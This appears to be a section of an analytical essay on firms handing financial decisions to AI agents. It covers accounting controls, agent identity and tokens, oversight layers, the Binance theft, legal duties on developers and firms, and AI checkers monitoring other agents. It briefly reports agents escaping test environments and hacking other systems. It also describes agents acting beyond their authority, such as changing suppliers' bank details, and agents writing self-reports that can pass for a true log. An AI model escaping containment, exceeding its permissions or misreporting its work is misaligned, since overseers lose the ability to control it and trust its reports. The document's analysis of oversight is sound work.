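### Handing over the decision

Commercial lock-in limits whom a firm can buy from. A firm can also hand over decisions in a way that is hard to reverse, and either can happen without the other. A bank may depend on the same make of mainframe for forty years while its own staff decide who gets a loan. Another bank could change its AI supplier every year and never again employ anyone who knows why it refuses a loan.

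The rule for switching assumes somebody can estimate the gain and has the authority to act on it. In the first year after an agent starts choosing which invoices to pay, the clerks who used to choose may still work at the firm and could take over next week. Ten years later they have left, and the managers judge the agent mainly by reports it wrote. To take the decision back, the firm would have to hire and train people for work it can no longer teach. David saw the same difficulty in retraining typists, although they still had a skill to convert.

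Competition makes it harder still for a firm to return to human decisions, since it may lose customers to rivals that keep their agents. When many firms and public agencies are locked in at once, the result is close to the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Portable notes and open protocols would do little about this. They make it easier to replace one agent with another, and they may encourage firms to hand over more decisions by pushing down prices. A law requiring suppliers to let customers leave would protect the $40,000 a year in the accounting example, but the firm would still have no one who could do the accounts.

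Layering stays reversible for longest, because the old screens still work and some staff still use them. A firm that replaces its accounting system with agents could restore the software from a backup, but it might not be able to get back the people who knew how to use it. A company founded around agents never had such staff, so to handle its own payments without agents it would have to hire people from firms that still did the work by hand, if enough of those firms were left.

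## Where oversight has to sit

Oversight of the $48,000 invoice depends on which program releases the money, who can change that program, and who can find out afterwards what it did. Agents can change all three even where the old software stays in place.

### The checks on one invoice

When an agent works through the accounting system, the firm keeps its existing checks, including approval limits. Under *separation of duties*, whoever enters an invoice or adds a supplier cannot also approve the payment, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The system's log records which account did what and when, and an auditor or a court can ask to see it.

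The designers of these checks expected people to do the typing. A clerk who misunderstands a discount might enter 60 wrong invoices a day, so a weekly review would catch the mistake after about 300. An agent could enter 300 in a few minutes. If each is for $2,000, none reaches the $10,000 limit, and the firm could pay $600,000 on faulty invoices before the review. A cap on what one account can pay in a day would help. Firms had less need of one when typing speed limited how many invoices a clerk could enter.

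The log can also record the wrong party. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people now commonly share their own login details with agents. When a clerk does this, the log attributes the agent's actions to the clerk. If a supplier's bank details change, the auditor cannot tell whether the clerk or the agent changed them, and the clerk cannot prove it was the agent.

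*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry lets a purchasing agent use an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the agent's authority and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. None of this requires the old software to malfunction, because the account had permission for everything the agent did.

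In displacement from above, the firm loses these checks along with the accounting system. It can rebuild the limit in code and restore separation of duties by letting the agent propose payments that only the manager's account can release. The log is easier to overlook, because an agent can write a fluent description of its own work that looks like one. For the log to be useful as evidence, the database itself has to write it, to a file that the agent has no permission to edit. Auditors also know the common accounting packages and have standard tests for them, but would have to study a home-made system from scratch.

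A firm that bypassed the old software never had these checks, so outsiders have to ask about them. Its bank sees payments but not approvals, and an auditor comes only if a law, a lender or an investor requires one. In Britain, a private company can generally skip the annual audit if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of at most £15 million, assets of at most £7.5 million, and at most 50 employees. Headcount was a reasonable sign of size when companies had to hire to grow, but a company run by agents can easily stay within the employee limit. If its assets are also within the limit, it could turn over £80 million a year without an audit. Banks and insurers cannot use this exemption, but many other businesses can.

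| | Layering | Displacement from above | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | The accounting system enforces it | Works only if the firm writes new code for it | Exists only if the founders think of it |
| Separation of duties | User accounts enforce it, unless staff lend the agent their logins | The firm must divide permissions in the new database | One founder and one agent may hold every permission |
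| Log | Complete, but may name a person for the agent's actions | The database must keep one that the agent cannot edit | The same need, with no old log to copy |
| Who can look | Managers, auditors, courts | The same people, with more work; the agent's supplier may hold some of the evidence | The founders; an auditor or regulator only if something requires one |

### Giving the agent its own identity

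Several proposals would put checks around the agent instead of relying on its good behaviour. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the two approaches to road safety, which depends on traffic lights as well as driver training. Their equivalent of traffic lights includes an *agent ID*, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. *Identity binding* would link that copy to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release it for a court case.

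*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an agent that serves one user across many websites and begins to malfunction. Each website can block the agent, but it can move on to new ones, and a careless user may ignore the complaints. If the agent had an ID, the websites could recognise that they were all dealing with the same one.

The accounting system can use an identity to check who is making a request, but it also needs a way to check what the agent may do. When someone lets a calendar app read their account without giving it their password, the account provider issues the app a *token*, a piece of data the app sends with each request. The same method can work for agents. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a token for delegated work should name both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. The accounting log could then show that an agent drafted the invoice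 on the clerk's behalf.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes credentials that would let any outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed. In the paper's example, a traveller who wants an agent to book a flight could put a credit card number and a budget in the agent's instructions and hope that it keeps to the budget. It would be safer for the booking service to store the card and enforce the spending limit. In the same way, a firm could issue its agent a token for drafting invoices from existing suppliers, up to $10,000 each, until Friday. The accounting system would refuse anything else, even if the agent misread its instructions or a fraudster misled it. The best argument for delegated credentials is that their limits do not depend on the agent's judgment.

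Agents also hand work to other agents. A manager who can approve $50,000 might give a purchasing agent authority for $10,000, and that agent might start a helper that only needs to read invoices. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would prevent people and agents from passing on more authority than they hold. But *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the main existing standard assumes one person consents once and authority is then delegated only once. No standard format exists for recording longer chains. Firms that use the existing standard unchanged tend to let the agent reuse a person's token or give it a permanent key with broad access, which brings back the problem with the log.

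Official guidance on agent identity and authorization is still being developed. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing standards could work for agents. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In September NIST (2026) finished separate guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, but the agent project was still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's first phase covers agents inside an organisation but not external agents from untrusted sources, so it doesn't yet help a supplier that receives an order from an unknown newcomer's agent.

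One reason to take time over standards is that, as Chan and colleagues warn, a bad one is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The internet's routing system lets any network announce that it has a route to any other, without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies such announcements.

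The main weakness of agent IDs is that they only help where other people check them. They also make it easier for a shop to recognise an agent and refuse it, so makers of personal agents have a reason to resist them. Certificates of an agent's behaviour can be unreliable too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

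### Approving and undoing what agents do

An identified agent with a valid token can still pay a fraudulent $9,000 invoice. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose *oversight layers*, which detect when an agent's action needs attention and let someone reject the action or supply missing information. A firm can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other firm has one, so these layers are easier to adopt than IDs.

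Oversight that depends on people is limited by their attention. If a manager now receives 200 invoices a day and each needs five minutes, reading them properly would take almost 17 hours. NIST calls the likely result consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit it by sending someone login requests until the person approves one to make them stop, and an agent that asks permission too often teaches its user to approve requests for the same reason. Raising the approval limit would shorten the queue, but more money would be paid out without review.

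NIST mentions another approach, in which a person approves the agent's "flight plan" in advance. The manager might allow payments to 30 named suppliers at contract prices, and the agent would ask only when an invoice fell outside the plan. The manager then makes one decision carefully instead of 200 quickly. But a mistake in the plan would affect every invoice it covered until somebody noticed.

*Rollbacks* are ways to undo an agent's actions. This is routine in a ledger, where an accountant can cancel a wrong entry with an opposite one and leave both visible. Recovering a bank transfer is much harder once the recipient has moved the money. A firm could make more of its payments reversible by holding any transfer to a new bank account for two days. This would give the firm time to telephone the supplier, though honest suppliers would wait slightly longer to be paid.

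If an agent's transactions can be reversed, the other party takes on risk. A supplier that has shipped forty laptops wants to know that its payment is final. Chan and colleagues also worry that developers and users will supervise agents less carefully if someone else bears the cost of correcting mistakes. They suggest insurance terms that leave users with part of the loss, such as a deductible. Some actions, such as a robot physically harming someone, cannot be undone.

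### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write software from a plain description. The security executive Ori Segal disagreed about how much AI mattered, telling The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

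Most of the public account comes from the victim, which has reason to make the attack sound hard to prevent. Still, the theft shows a risk of layering that is easy to miss in the invoice example. An agent working inside a firm's systems is already past the defences that keep strangers out, and whoever takes control of the agent gains its access. Good identification and an accurate log would mainly help investigators afterwards. Narrow, short-lived permissions could reduce the loss, as could a limit at the point where the money leaves, set in a system the agent cannot change. After the theft, Binance rebuilt its systems and cancelled credentials linked to the engineers involved.

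Cryptocurrency is an extreme case because no bank can reverse the transfers. A firm that pays suppliers through a bank has a better chance of getting some of its money back.

### Duties on the companies that make the models

Governments have so far put most new legal duties on AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

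New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law will go further from 2028 by requiring large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so.

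Oversight could start with developers because there are few of them and their products are widely used. If one model handles invoices at 10,000 firms and misreads a new invoice format, its developer can correct the fault once for all of them. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, and a small firm could not test a model thoroughly. These duties also apply under all three patterns, since a newcomer with no accounting software still needs a model.

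A developer doesn't know that a particular firm wants a manager to approve purchases above $10,000, or whether the firm has given its agent the manager's login. A model could pass an audit in Illinois and still pay a fraudulent invoice. The American state laws are meant to prevent severe risks from the most advanced models, and a wrong payment is far less serious. Developers also have little control over models that companies download and run themselves.

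Penalties also differ widely. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but at most $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue, for a first violation in New York.

The European Commission may soon test its powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have strong powers over the models that companies sell but weaker ones over what happens in their laboratories.

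### Duties on the firms that use agents

The firm that installs an invoice agent chooses the agent's permissions, knows its own rules and keeps the savings. It is therefore the natural party to hold responsible, and older laws often do so without mentioning AI. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States must report each year on whether their financial controls work. This duty is the same whether a clerk or an agent enters the invoices, so an agent with the manager's login would already be a problem for the company's executives and auditor.

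Courts and tribunals can also hold firms responsible for what their AI agents say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website's chatbot had given about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but a firm whose agent promises a supplier the wrong price should expect the same treatment.

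The weakness is that most firms are not listed and most mistakes never reach a tribunal. A forty-person firm may have nobody who understands what its agent can do. Firms also compete on cost, so each has a reason to cut back on reviews when its rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues made the same argument about human work in general. Holding a firm liable after a loss does little if the firm is new, has few assets and has already spent the money.

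Regulators of particular trades can act before a loss occurs. They know which mistakes matter in their field, and they can make a licence depend on named people checking the work, as England's regulator of solicitors did with Garfield.Law. For newcomers that bypass the old firms, this is often the only outside check they are certain to face. But it works only in trades that require a licence, and a company that buys and resells laptops needs none, however few people it employs. Audit rules could cover more of that gap. If Britain judged size by turnover alone, the £80 million company run by agents would need an audit like any other company with that turnover.

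### AI systems that check one another

None of these bodies has enough people to read what millions of agents do. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all work in a research team at Google, propose that AI systems do much of the checking. Developers now train models partly on people's judgments of their answers, and Evans and colleagues doubt that this method can work for billions of agents. They argue that human societies do not depend on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because it has defined roles, such as judge and attorney, that different people can fill. In their view, agents will need similar institutions, and these "agent institutions" should get as much effort as the agents.

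They suggest, for example, that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine whether another agency's risk scores met constitutional standards. People would still hold some of the roles. They see the alternative as a financial regulator sending "business school graduates armed with Excel spreadsheets" to catch trading systems that collude in ways no spreadsheet would reveal.

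The proposal extends separation of duties to machines. One agent drafts the $48,000 invoice, and another, with its own account and no power to pay, compares the draft with the order and the delivery record. The checker works as fast as the agent it checks and does not tire. Such checkers could reduce the manager's 200 approvals to a manageable number by forwarding only the doubtful ones.

How much safety this adds depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of false invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). If both run on the same model and fail in exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 5%. If a shared blind spot accounts for one of each agent's five percentage points and their other mistakes are unrelated, about 1.2% of false invoices get past both, more than four times as many as with no shared blind spot.

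Evans and colleagues offer experimental evidence that models reasoning through hard problems produce a kind of internal debate, and that encouraging this debate makes their answers more accurate. They don't test whether AI systems can audit one another, such as whether a labour department's AI would catch a company's AI.

They do offer a principle that a firm could apply now: "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". An invoice agent and its checker come close to breaking it if they are from the same supplier and run on the same model. Buying the checker from another company costs more and gives the firm two contracts to manage, but it makes the two systems less likely to miss the same errors. Someone at the firm still has to read the checker's reports and have the authority to stop the payment.
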